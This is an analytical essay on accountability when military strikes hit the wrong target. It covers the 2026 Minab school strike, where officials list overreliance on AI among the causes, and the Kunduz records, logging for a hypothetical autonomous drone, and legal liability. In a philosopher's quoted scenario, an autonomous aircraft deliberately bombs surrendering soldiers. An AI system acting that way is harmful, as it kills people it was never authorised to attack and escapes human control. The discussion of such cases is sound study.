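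By 11 March a preliminary American assessment had found the United States at fault, and the Pentagon had opened a formal investigation, according to OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026). President Trump first blamed Iran, then said he was not certain, and later said he would accept the investigation's results. By early July the administration had still not directly accepted blame. The military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been hit, an official told the Associated Press in a report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

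The UN mission concluded in September that an American Tomahawk had been aimed at the school and that the strike was a war crime. American officials call the strike an accident. Both accounts of the targeting could be correct, because planners may have deliberately targeted the building in the belief that it was part of a naval base. The two sides would still disagree about whether such a mistake can be a crime.

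Most public information about the cause of the Minab strike comes from unnamed officials. The school shares a block with buildings that the navy of Iran's Revolutionary Guard uses, and Just Security considers those buildings a lawful target. A source in WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165* said Central Command took the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. The Decoder, summarising a Los Angeles Times report, adds that an analyst had flagged the change at the site in 2019, but the note was in a database not connected to the one planners used. If so, the military had more than six years to correct the entry.

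There were also fewer people to catch the error. ProPublica reported that the Pentagon had dissolved its programme for reducing civilian harm, and Schwartz's *Inquiry blames US for deadly strike on Iran school* reports that Central Command had one person assigned to that work when the war began. Human Rights Watch argued in *Iran* (2026) that relying on outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions.

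Central Command received the investigators' findings in April. An official told CNN, in a story carried by KEYT, that the command then needed to investigate further because the failures went back years. In May the command's head said the inquiry was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). Members of Congress demanded the findings in July, as Stewart and Ali reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026). In October, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the Pentagon would not publish before the elections on 3 November, although the work had been almost finished for months.

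### Whether AI contributed to the Minab strike

American forces used AI to choose targets in the war. Particle News quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, as saying that they used "a variety of advanced AI tools" and that humans approved the strike. The Decoder names the Maven targeting platform and Anthropic's Claude. These reports do not show that software put the school on the target list.

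Sources disagree about AI's role in the Minab strike. In March, sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people. Semafor explained that the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets, whereas the Minab base was a fixed site the military already knew about. In September, Bloomberg cited officials involved in the unpublished review who listed overreliance on AI among the causes, along with flawed intelligence, old satellite images and staff cuts. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's report, but its headline attributes more to AI than the officials did.

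Both accounts could be partly true. People may have left the wrong entry in the database years earlier, and planners may then have trusted software that read the same entry and did not flag it. The old data is the better-supported cause. To determine what the software contributed, investigators would need a record of what it recommended for this site, which data it used and what the person who approved the strike saw.

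On 16 September, witnesses at a congressional hearing in Washington warned that human approval may not ensure control when AI helps identify targets, because AI shortens the time available to intervene. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that their concern went beyond autonomous weapons. Speed is a problem, but more time would not necessarily have saved either building. The Kunduz crew had 68 minutes, and the Minab entry had been out of date for years. The people who approved those attacks also needed information that could contradict what they already believed.

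### The records from Kunduz

Hickman's team could reconstruct the Kunduz attack in detail because the aircraft had recorded so much.

| Record | What it established |
|---|---|
| Crew intercom and radio | A sensor operator had found the correct building, and the navigator did not tell the controller |
| Sensor video | Nobody at the hospital was acting in a hostile way |
| Tracking data from the Afghan convoy | The convoy was about 9 km from its target when the commander ordered the attack |
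| Email time stamps | The map of protected sites reached a crew member's computer the day after the attack |
| No-strike database | The military had listed the hospital since October 2014 |

The convoy data mattered most for judging the commander. He said he believed the Afghans had stopped near the target under fire, but the tracking data and the video both contradicted this. If investigators had had only witness accounts, they might have accepted that he was defending troops in danger.

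Even these records had errors and gaps. The first transcript attributed the last-minute radio call to the wrong speaker, and the team corrected it by listening to the garbled audio again. The team had to rely on people's memories for the commander's conversations with Afghan officers, which went through an interpreter. In the 2003 Patriot shootdown, the battalion's data recorders were broken, and investigators never determined why the system had reported a missile.

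The important records for the Minab strike are probably in offices, because the Tomahawk flew to coordinates that people had given it. Early in the inquiry, investigators did not fully understand how the old data had reached Central Command or why nobody had verified it. They needed the history of the database entry, including who last reviewed it, and a list of everyone who approved the target.

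### What an autonomous weapon should log

Suppose Petrel, the hypothetical drone that hunts missile boats without a radio link, sinks a ferry. The software may have a design fault, someone may have given it a bad setting, the commander may have had bad intelligence, or the enemy may have interfered. Investigators can tell these causes apart only if they can repeat the drone's decision and change one thing at a time.

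| Possible cause | Records needed | Result that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Design fault | Original images and radar data, software version, and the score for every vessel examined | The same software chooses the ferry again, with correct settings and in conditions it was approved for |
| Bad parameter | The signed order, the settings loaded, the settings in use during the flight, and the name of anyone who changed them | The settings differ from the order, or the software rejects the ferry once investigators correct them |
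| Bad intelligence | Every report the commander relied on, with its source and date, and any later correction | The reports showed no ferry route, or a correction never reached the ship |
| Enemy interference | Satellite signals, the drone's own estimate of its position, radio noise, and a check that nobody altered the software | The satellite position jumps while the drone's own estimate does not |

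For example, a drone flying at 360 knots covers a tenth of a nautical mile each second. If its satellite receiver shows it moving three miles in one second, the signal is false. Investigators can see this only if the drone stores the satellite position separately from the position given by its other sensors. A log of only the combined position used for steering would hide the difference.

Several causes may apply at once, as they did at Kunduz. If an enemy's false signal pushes Petrel two miles out of its search area, the enemy's interference is one cause. If engineers had promised that the drone would tolerate a three-mile error, its failure to meet that specification is another. If they had promised only one mile, and intelligence officers had warned of interference beyond that limit, investigators would look at the commander's decision to launch. Investigators therefore need both the limits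 that engineers declared before the flight and the flight data.

The Kunduz strike also shows why the log must include the options the weapon rejected. The recordings were most revealing at the moment when the sensor operator saw the correct building and the crew stayed with the wrong one. If Petrel stored only its final choice, investigators would not know that it had also detected a missile boat and scored it slightly lower, or that its camera and radar had given conflicting readings.

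Petrel destroys itself when it attacks, so it has to send its flight data beforehand, perhaps in a last message. A small image of 30 kilobytes would take 24 seconds to send over a weak link of 10 kilobits per second, and the drone would fly 2.4 nautical miles in that time. The scores and position alone might need 200 bytes and take a sixth of a second, which gives a jammer less time to block them. But investigators would need the image to rerun the software.

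The drone could also drop a floating recorder, as some naval aircraft do when they crash. An enemy might find it first, so the Navy would have to encrypt its data, which the Russians failed to do with the drones that Ukraine recovered.

An office outside the unit that launched the weapon should hold a copy of these records, all timed by the same clock. Investigators could use the convoy's position as evidence against the Kunduz commander only because they could match it to the minute he gave the order.

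Records can prevent attacks as well as explain them. After Kunduz, the military began loading the no-strike list onto aircraft before take-off. An autonomous weapon that attacks targets on land could carry the same list and log each check of a target against it. The list would not have saved the school in Minab if it was as out of date as the target database, and it would not protect a moving ferry.

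### Safety inquiries and disciplinary inquiries

Hickman's inquiry had to both find lessons for future operations and recommend who should answer for the attack. Aviation usually separates these tasks. Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, which sets international rules for civil aircraft accidents, the sole purpose of a safety investigation is prevention, and blame is left to other proceedings.

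The US Air Force has a similar arrangement for serious crashes. A safety board looks for the cause and can promise witnesses that the service will not use their confidential statements to discipline them. It can extend the promise to contractors who designed or maintained the equipment. A second board then collects its own testimony for a public report, which commanders and courts can use. Both boards get the factual evidence, such as flight data and wreckage.

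At Kunduz, investigators had to warn any witness they suspected of a crime about the right to remain silent. Under a promise of confidentiality, the commander might have been franker about why he ordered the attack, and the navigator about why the second set of observations never reached the ground. Nobody can know whether they would have. The combined inquiry still produced lessons quickly. Hickman sent interim recommendations on 24 October, three weeks after the attack, and headquarters issued an order based on them two days later.

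The Minab strike is a better argument for separating safety investigations from decisions about fault. The findings reached Central Command in April, and officials were still withholding them in October. Within weeks, a safety board could have warned everyone who maintains target databases, without waiting for its superiors to decide who was at fault. The Pentagon may have sent such a warning privately.

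The aviation model does not fit wrong attacks perfectly. Pilots who talk to a safety board may fly the same aircraft next week, so they have a personal interest in finding the fault. The people in a hospital or school have no part in the military's safety system, and a confidential inquiry can look to them like a way to protect the attackers. States also have a duty to investigate possible war crimes, and promising witnesses confidentiality does not remove it. The safety board and the war crimes investigators would therefore both need the weapon's logs, and the promise could cover only what a witness told the board.

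Confidentiality could be especially useful with autonomous weapons because many witnesses would be engineers and testers whose employers fear lawsuits. An engineer who admits knowing that Petrel confused ferries with missile boats could help prevent another sinking. But the families of the ferry's passengers might learn of the fault only if the second inquiry also found it in the test reports.

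## Who is legally responsible when an autonomous weapon fails

Once investigators know why an autonomous weapon attacked the wrong target, criminal courts, senior officers considering discipline, foreign governments with a claim, and judges in lawsuits against the manufacturer each look for a different kind of fault when deciding who is responsible. The same facts can therefore lead to a penalty in one process and none in another.

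Suppose a US Army colonel expects jamming and sends an armed drone to search 12 km of road for enemy armoured carriers between 02:00 and 04:00. Nobody can contact it after launch. At 03:10 it destroys a bus and kills 30 civilians, inside the area that the colonel approved. A captain prepared the order and loaded the drone's settings, a company wrote its recognition software, and officials in Washington approved the weapon. None of them wanted to kill civilians. The cause could be any of these:

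- Known defect: testers had found that the software accepted one bus in four as an armoured carrier. The colonel read their report, knew that buses used the road at night, and launched anyway.
- Untested update: two days earlier the company had sent new software to correct a battery fault. It also changed how the drone recognised vehicles, but nobody retested it, and the colonel relied on results from the old version.
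- Wrong area: the captain typed one wrong digit in the order, which moved one end of the search area into a town. The colonel signed it without checking a map.
- Enemy spoofing: the drone's settings excluded a village in the middle of the search area. False satellite signals shifted its estimate of its own position by a kilometre, and it attacked a bus in the village.
- Unforeseeable error: the tests were thorough, the information about traffic was recent, and nobody had any warning. The software accepted the bus for reasons that engineers cannot explain.

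### The commander's own crime

To convict the colonel of a war crime, a prosecutor would have to prove that she caused the deaths and had a guilty state of mind. In *Autonomous Weapons and International Law*, Ford, a US Army lawyer, finds causation easy to show when a weapon acts soon after launch, as when an operator fires a missile that destroys an obviously civilian aircraft ten seconds later. Causation is harder to show if someone activates a weapon in January and it picks out an airliner from among many aircraft in April. Ford would then ask how accurate the software was, whether the commander understood its limits, and whether testers had tried it in the same surroundings. The colonel's drone attacked 70 minutes into its search, so a court would probably accept that her order caused the deaths.

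The commander's state of mind is a bigger obstacle to prosecution. Ford writes that ordinary negligence is not enough for a war crime. If she did not intend the crime, the prosecutor must prove gross or culpable negligence, which the jurist Antonio Cassese described as conduct "blatantly at odds with the prescribed standards". Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015) describes the law more narrowly, with people directly responsible only if they launch the weapon intending to commit a crime.

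International courts have not settled whether recklessness is enough to make someone criminally responsible for an unlawful attack on civilians. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness for some of these attacks, whereas the statute of the International Criminal Court (ICC) refers to "intentionally directing attacks" against civilians. In 2007 ICC judges were willing to hold people jointly responsible if they knew their common plan risked a crime and accepted that outcome. Ford suggests that this reasoning could cover planners and commanders who agree to use a weapon they know cannot tell civilians from combatants. But in 2014 the ICC's appeals judges required virtual certainty that the crime would follow.

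The outcome of the known-defect case could depend on this disagreement. If four buses use the road and the drone examines each one, there is a 68% chance that it accepts at least one as a target, provided that its errors are independent and no armoured carrier appears first. A court could call that launch reckless, but 68% is far below virtual certainty. The United States has not joined the ICC, so any trial would more likely be a US court-martial, which can convict an officer of involuntary manslaughter for an unlawful killing through culpable negligence.

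The other causes are much harder to prosecute. Relying on old test results after an update is probably ordinary negligence, unless the colonel knew that nobody had tested the new version. The same goes for signing an order without looking at a map. The captain made a typing error and had no criminal intent. If the cause was spoofing or an unforeseeable error, nobody had a guilty mind unless the colonel ignored a warning.

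Engineers are often harder to prosecute than officers. Ford cites the legal scholars Tim McFarland and Tim McCormack, who found no war crimes case based on acts the accused committed before the armed conflict began. That lack of precedent would help an engineer who designed the drone badly in peacetime, but not the engineer who sent the update during the war. A prosecutor would still have to prove what the second engineer knew.

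### Why command responsibility fits badly

Command responsibility makes commanders liable for their subordinates' crimes. Ford takes the doctrine's requirements from the Čelebići case, which concerned a prison camp in Bosnia. The commander must have controlled the subordinates, known or had reason to know of their crimes, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them.

Command responsibility does not apply to any version of the bus attack, because no subordinate has committed a crime. Human Rights Watch points out that a machine can kill civilians but cannot have the state of mind that would make the killing criminal. The colonel also cannot punish a drone, and although she could have prevented the attack by not launching it, she lacked the effective control that the doctrine requires once the drone was out of contact.

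Ford concludes that a machine is not a "subordinate" within the meaning of the Geneva Conventions. One dictionary definition allows a subordinate to be a thing, and prosecutors need not name individual offenders if they can show that the offenders belonged to a unit under the commander's control. But such a unit consists of people, who can commit crimes. Ford also concludes that a weapon autonomous enough to disobey would break the relationship between superior and subordinate anyway.

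The doctrine still applies to crimes committed by the people using the weapon. If the captain had drawn the search area around a bus route to kill the passengers, the captain would have committed a crime, and the colonel could be liable for ignoring signs of it.

Human Rights Watch is most concerned about attacks that commanders have no warning of. A commander may be innocent when a soldier unexpectedly murders civilians, but a court can still convict the soldier, whereas there may be nobody to convict when an autonomous drone unexpectedly kills them.

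### Command responsibility as a model for control

Some lawyers still use the doctrine of command responsibility to work out what a commander must control and know. Miller (2021), a US Army lawyer, writes in *Command Responsibility* that commanders do not control every pull of a trigger but are responsible because they control the wider operation. He proposes defining meaningful human control as the control that responsible command requires. Under this definition, the commander must understand what the weapon can and cannot do, be able to limit at least where and when it operates, and be able to investigate if it does something unexpected.

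Miller's example is a tank-hunting weapon that mistakes other vehicles for tanks slightly more often than a person would. The commander could restrict it to stretches of road far from towns, use it when traffic is light, and set up roadblocks to keep civilians out. Closer to a town, she might also have to exclude hospitals and crowded districts. If that was not enough, a person would have to supervise the weapon, and the commander would have to make sure it stopped attacking if jamming cut off the supervisor.

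The doctrine also includes a test of knowledge. In the Blaškić case, appeals judges held that knowing about "any kind of risk, however low" was not enough for criminal liability. But a commander has reason to know of a likely crime after hearing that some soldiers are violent or have been drinking before a mission. Ford thinks the equivalent for an autonomous weapon is information that it cannot reliably distinguish civilians from combatants. The colonel in the known-defect case had such information.

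The law is less clear on how hard a commander must look for warnings. Miller says commanders must seek out reasonably available information, whereas Human Rights Watch writes that they are liable for negligently failing to find something out only if alarming information had already reached them. Miller's view has some support in the ICC's statute, which uses the words "should have known", and Human Rights Watch's view has some in the Yugoslavia tribunal's test of whether the commander "had reason to know". In the case of the untested update, nobody warned the colonel, but she could have discovered the change by comparing two version numbers.

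Human Rights Watch also asks whether one machine's mistake puts commanders on notice about every machine of the same model. It should if they all run the same software. But learning that a machine mistook a bus for an armoured carrier may not alert commanders to a different fault, such as failing to detect pedestrians beside a real carrier.

Miller goes further, writing that a commander who failed to take necessary measures may be criminally liable for the weapon's inappropriate use of force. That is hard to accept while the doctrine requires a crime by a subordinate. Miller's model is more useful for judging whether the colonel's own decision to launch was grossly negligent.

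### Discipline within the army

Armed forces can punish much smaller faults. A US court-martial can convict an officer of dereliction of duty for simple negligence, and superiors can reprimand someone or remove them from command without a trial. After the attack on the Kunduz hospital, the US military used such measures and prosecuted nobody.

In the wrong-area case, the captain might receive a reprimand for the typing error and the colonel a heavier penalty for not checking the map. The colonel could also face discipline for relying on test results from before the update. Miller thinks that if the colonel had relied on a higher commander's inaccurate assessment of the drone, that commander could face discipline for failing to train subordinates properly. The colonel could still be liable if she should have known the assessment was wrong.

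Discipline is flexible, but the army is judging itself, and a reprimand may seem trivial to the families of 30 dead passengers.

### State responsibility

The United States might have to answer for the attack even if no individual was guilty. Under the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, a state is responsible for conduct that is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. Ford suggests treating the drone as an "entity" that the state has empowered to act for it, which would make the state responsible for acts that nobody anticipated. A simpler argument is that the colonel and the captain are state officials, and a state answers for its officials even when they exceed their orders.

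The articles do not generally require proof of intent, so the harder question is whether the United States breached an obligation. It probably failed to take feasible precautions in the known-defect case, and perhaps also in the cases of the update and the wrong area. But Miller compares an unforeseeable error to a satellite-guided bomb that develops an unexpected fault and hits a civilian building. Such a strike would probably not violate the law of war, because the commander and pilot reasonably relied on the guidance system. If that is right, the victims' government would have no claim under that law, although the United States could still choose to pay compensation.

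A state can also try to excuse a breach, for instance by pleading force majeure, an irresistible or unforeseen event beyond its control. Spoofing would be a weak basis for that plea, since the colonel expected electronic warfare when she chose the drone.

If the claim succeeds, the state must make full reparation. But the International Court of Justice can hear a case only if it has jurisdiction, and the victims' government may not want to bring one. Human Rights Watch lists three exceptions that can block families' suits against the US government in American courts, which cover policy decisions, combat activities in wartime and claims that arise abroad. The combat exception blocked a suit by relatives of passengers on Iran Air Flight 655, which the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down in 1988. In a 1996 settlement with Iran, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million for the Iranian victims,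 without accepting legal liability.

### Suing the manufacturer

The families could sue the company for negligence or for making a defective drone, and would not have to prove intent to win. Human Rights Watch expects such suits to fail. A manufacturing defect means a product does not match its design, and courts appear not to have applied the idea to software. Civilian deaths do not prove a defect, because the law of war permits some incidental harm. To prove a design defect, the families might need expensive experts to describe a safer alternative, and the government could refuse to release information about the technology.

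The company would also claim protection as a military contractor. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the US Supreme Court protected suppliers of military equipment from some claims about bad design. This protection applies only if the government approved precise specifications, the equipment conformed to them, and the supplier warned the government about the dangers.

In 2015 Human Rights Watch said that contractors were immune from claims arising from wartime activities. That protection is much narrower after the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026). The contractor Fluor had employed a Taliban operative at an American base in Afghanistan, where he carried out a suicide bombing in 2016. Winston Hencely, a soldier wounded in the attack, sued Fluor for negligent supervision. The court held by six votes to three that federal law did not bar the suit, because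 the government had neither ordered nor authorised the conduct Hencely complained about.

The dissenting judges thought the suit would lead courts to examine military decisions in a combat zone. Congress could pass a law to restore wider protection or restrict it further, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor...* (2026).

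Plaintiffs can now proceed by showing a gap between what the government wanted and what the company did, as Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* explains. The untested update could be one if the company changed the recognition software without the Army's approval. If the Army ordered the change and decided to skip the tests, the company would have a much better defence.

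*Hencely* concerned services, so *Boyle* remains the closer precedent for a drone. But the U.S. Supreme Court pointed out that *Boyle* generally gives no protection for a stock model, or where the specifications did not address the alleged defect. For example, if a contract specifies an air conditioner's cooling capacity but not how to build it, the manufacturer can still be liable for leaving out a safety feature. A company that sold the Army a ready-made drone, under a contract that specified its range but not how often it could mistake a bus for a target, might also be liable. The families would still have to pay for the case and persuade an American court to hear a claim about deaths in a foreign war.

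The table gives the likely results. It leaves out command responsibility, which fails in all five cases because no subordinate committed a crime.

| Cause | Colonel's own crime | Discipline | State responsibility | Manufacturer's liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault required | Intent, or in some courts recklessness or gross negligence | Negligence, or less for removal from command | A breach of an obligation, usually without proof of intent | Negligence or a defect |
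| Known defect | Possible | Very likely | Strong claim | Weak claim if the company disclosed the defect |
| Untested update | Unlikely, unless she knew | Likely | Fairly strong claim | Strongest claim, if the company acted without approval |
| Wrong area | Unlikely | Likely for both officers | Fairly strong claim | None |
| Spoofing | No, unless she ignored warnings | Only if staff were careless | Depends on the precautions | Possible if the drone failed to meet its specification |
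| Unforeseeable error | No | No | Doubtful | Very difficult |

### The accountability-gap argument

Some critics think it is wrong to use autonomous weapons at all if nobody can fairly answer for what they do. In *Killer Robots*, the philosopher Sparrow (2007) imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers it knows are trying to surrender, perhaps because guarding prisoners would take too many resources. Sparrow holds that a war can be just only if someone can be responsible for the deaths in it. He argues that we owe the enemy that minimum of respect, and that grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why.

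Sparrow then rules out each candidate. The programmers are not to blame if they disclosed the machine's limitations, or if it learned to make choices they could not predict or control. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their adult children do. Sparrow thinks it is unfair to hold the commander responsible for the machine's choices if it really chooses its own targets, even though the commander accepted a risk, as an officer does when firing artillery that may miss. The machine cannot be responsible either, because punishment requires something that can suffer. Using such a weapon is therefore unfair either to its victims or to the officer who takes the blame.

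The argument is hard to apply to the bus. The colonel's drone compares images with patterns and attacks within limits that people set; it has no reasons of its own. Sparrow accepts that existing weapons are like artillery in this respect, and directs the argument at much more autonomous machines. In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow (2016) also makes an ethical case for autonomous targeting in specific settings.

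*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* replies that it is incoherent to imagine a machine that makes genuine decisions but bears no responsibility for them. Sparrow's comparison with child soldiers is a good answer, because children make real choices in battle but are too young to be fully responsible, and their commanders do not entirely control them. The comparison is much less convincing for image-recognition software.

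Human Rights Watch wants autonomous weapons banned because of the legal obstacles to holding individuals accountable for harm the weapons cause. It argues that individuals usually lack criminal intent, that command responsibility does not fit these cases, and that immunity blocks many lawsuits. This argument does not depend on the machine having a mind. The organisation accepts that assigning responsibility to the state would be relatively easy, but argues that only personal accountability deters people and shows victims that someone has condemned the wrong. A no-fault fund, like those for vaccine injuries, would pay the families without blaming anyone.

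### How far the replies succeed

War already causes deaths for which nobody is to blame, such as those from Miller's stray bomb. Sparrow anticipated this objection and answered that accidents are regrettable exceptions. A weapon is unethical, on his view, if it is typically impossible to hold anyone responsible for the deaths it causes. The colonel's drone does not clearly fail that test, because three of the five causes involve a human failing and spoofing may too.

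A force that uses many autonomous weapons has a weaker claim that a wrong attack was an accident. If each drone has a 0.5% chance of attacking civilians, a colonel who launches one can reasonably make that claim, but an army that launches 1,000 should expect about five such attacks. There may be nobody to convict for any one of them, but somebody decided that the error rate was acceptable and should have to explain why.

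Miller argues that an error is unforeseeable only the first time. This is right in principle, but drones launched together could all repeat the error before anyone learned of it.

Some argue that several people can share responsibility. Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* describes control as a chain of decisions by developers, commanders and operators, none of whom bears all the responsibility. GIGA, a German research institute, sees this division as part of the problem, because programmers cannot predict how learning software will develop, commanders do not understand how it decides, and manufacturers may know little about the battlefield.

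Sharing responsibility works well for compensation, since a government can pay for the combined effect of many small mistakes, but a criminal court cannot add those mistakes together to convict one person. In the case of the update, the engineer, the testers and the colonel may all have been careless, but perhaps none was grossly negligent.

Punishing reckless launches would close part of the gap, at least in courts that convict for recklessness or gross negligence. It would cover launching a weapon with a known defect, but not ordinary carelessness, which can kill just as many people. Crews of ordinary aircraft also escape prosecution for careless mistakes, but autonomous weapons could make this problem more common because people make more of the important decisions in offices and laboratories long before an attack.

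In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens (2015) propose that an officeholder agree in advance, in return for the prestige of the office, to answer for a machine's unpredictable actions, even without any other connection to them. Victims' families would then know whom to ask, and the officer's consent would partly answer Sparrow's objection that such blame is unfair. The agreement is a reasonable basis for a resignation or loss of command but a poor one for prison, because criminal law punishes people for their own fault, and a colonel under orders may have little freedom to refuse the office.

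### What a signature changes

An authorisation file records a weapon's limits, test results and known faults before launch. It could protect the commander who signs it or help to convict her. *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI* discusses an international declaration under which commanders should use "appropriate care". The paper interprets this as making conscious decisions about a particular situation, informed by how the system works, the commander's training, the target and the surroundings. A complete file is good evidence that the commander made such a decision, but her signature also proves what she knew about the weapon, including its faults.

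In the known-defect case, the file would damage the colonel's defense if it listed the one-in-four error rate, because she could hardly deny knowing about it. The company could use the same entry to show that it had warned the Army. A recorded reason for going ahead would help her only if it was a good one, such as a report that police had closed the road to buses. If the testers had left the defect out, the file would help her defense, and the testers would have to explain the omission.

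With the update, investigators could compare the software version in the file with the one on the drone. If an operator had confirmed that they matched, the colonel could fairly say that she relied on that check. If she had signed with the entry blank, her carelessness would look more serious.

In the wrong-area case, the file would help the colonel only if the captain had made the typing error after she signed the order. The error was already there when she signed, so her signature is evidence against her, though probably only of ordinary negligence.

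If the drone was spoofed, responsibility would depend largely on what engineers and intelligence officers had written. If the engineers had stated that the drone would detect false satellite signals and stop, the colonel could rely on that, and the company might have to explain why the drone did not meet its specification. If the file instead recorded that the enemy was sending false signals and that the drone could not detect them, she would have launched despite a plain warning.

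The file is most useful as a defence against blame for an unforeseeable error, because it shows that the tests and checks were thorough. It can serve this purpose only the first time the error happens, because the next commander's file should mention the bus, and whoever signs it will know that the error can happen.

A file matters less to the state's responsibility, because the state can be responsible no matter which official was at fault. The file could help the victims' government prove that the Army's precautions were poor, or help the United States prove that they were good. But the United States could keep it secret from the victims' government.

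Commanders might respond by trying not to learn about defects. Under the "had reason to know" standard, ignorance can be a defence for a commander who never received a warning. Compulsory entries make ignorance harder to claim, because an error rate left blank is a reason to ask questions.

### Whether commanders would take the blame for designers' faults

Officers may reasonably fear that signing an order will make them answer for software they cannot inspect. The colonel signed the order, but the mistake that killed the passengers may be in training images that an engineer chose years earlier. Prosecutors and superiors will find her much more easily than the engineer.

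Corn (2016), an expert on military law, proposes in *Autonomous weapons systems* to shift the focus of command responsibility from the field commander to the official who approved and bought the weapon. Corn reasons that a commander can influence soldiers' judgment through training, but engineers have already determined how the software will behave before the commander receives it. Under this proposal, the approving official would be criminally responsible if the weapon violated the law of war and the approval process had been objectively inadequate. Corn expects this threat to make officials more cautious.

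Corn admits that current doctrine cannot support this, since procurement officials rarely command anyone. It would also poorly fit some causes of the bus attack. An official who approved the drone despite the known defect deserves much of the blame, but did not type the wrong coordinate. If officials in Washington took all the blame, the colonel would have less reason to check whether buses used the road.

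Dividing responsibility according to what each person could know and change would be fairer. Testers would answer for the accuracy of the error rate in stated conditions, officials for deciding that the rate was acceptable, and the colonel for using the drone in those conditions. Just Security similarly argues that commanders do not need to write code, just as they do not need to understand the physics of a bullet, but must understand a weapon's risks. The colonel should not take the blame for a false figure from competent testers if she had no reason to doubt it, but she should answer for relying on a road full of buses on a correct figure that came from an empty test range.

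This division requires consequences for the people responsible for the entries. US law already punishes knowingly false statements to the government, including those by contractors. Honest mistakes would still mostly lead to discipline, contract penalties or compensation. The colonel would also need enough time and authority to refuse a launch. If a general ordered her to proceed with half the file blank, the general should answer for the missing entries.
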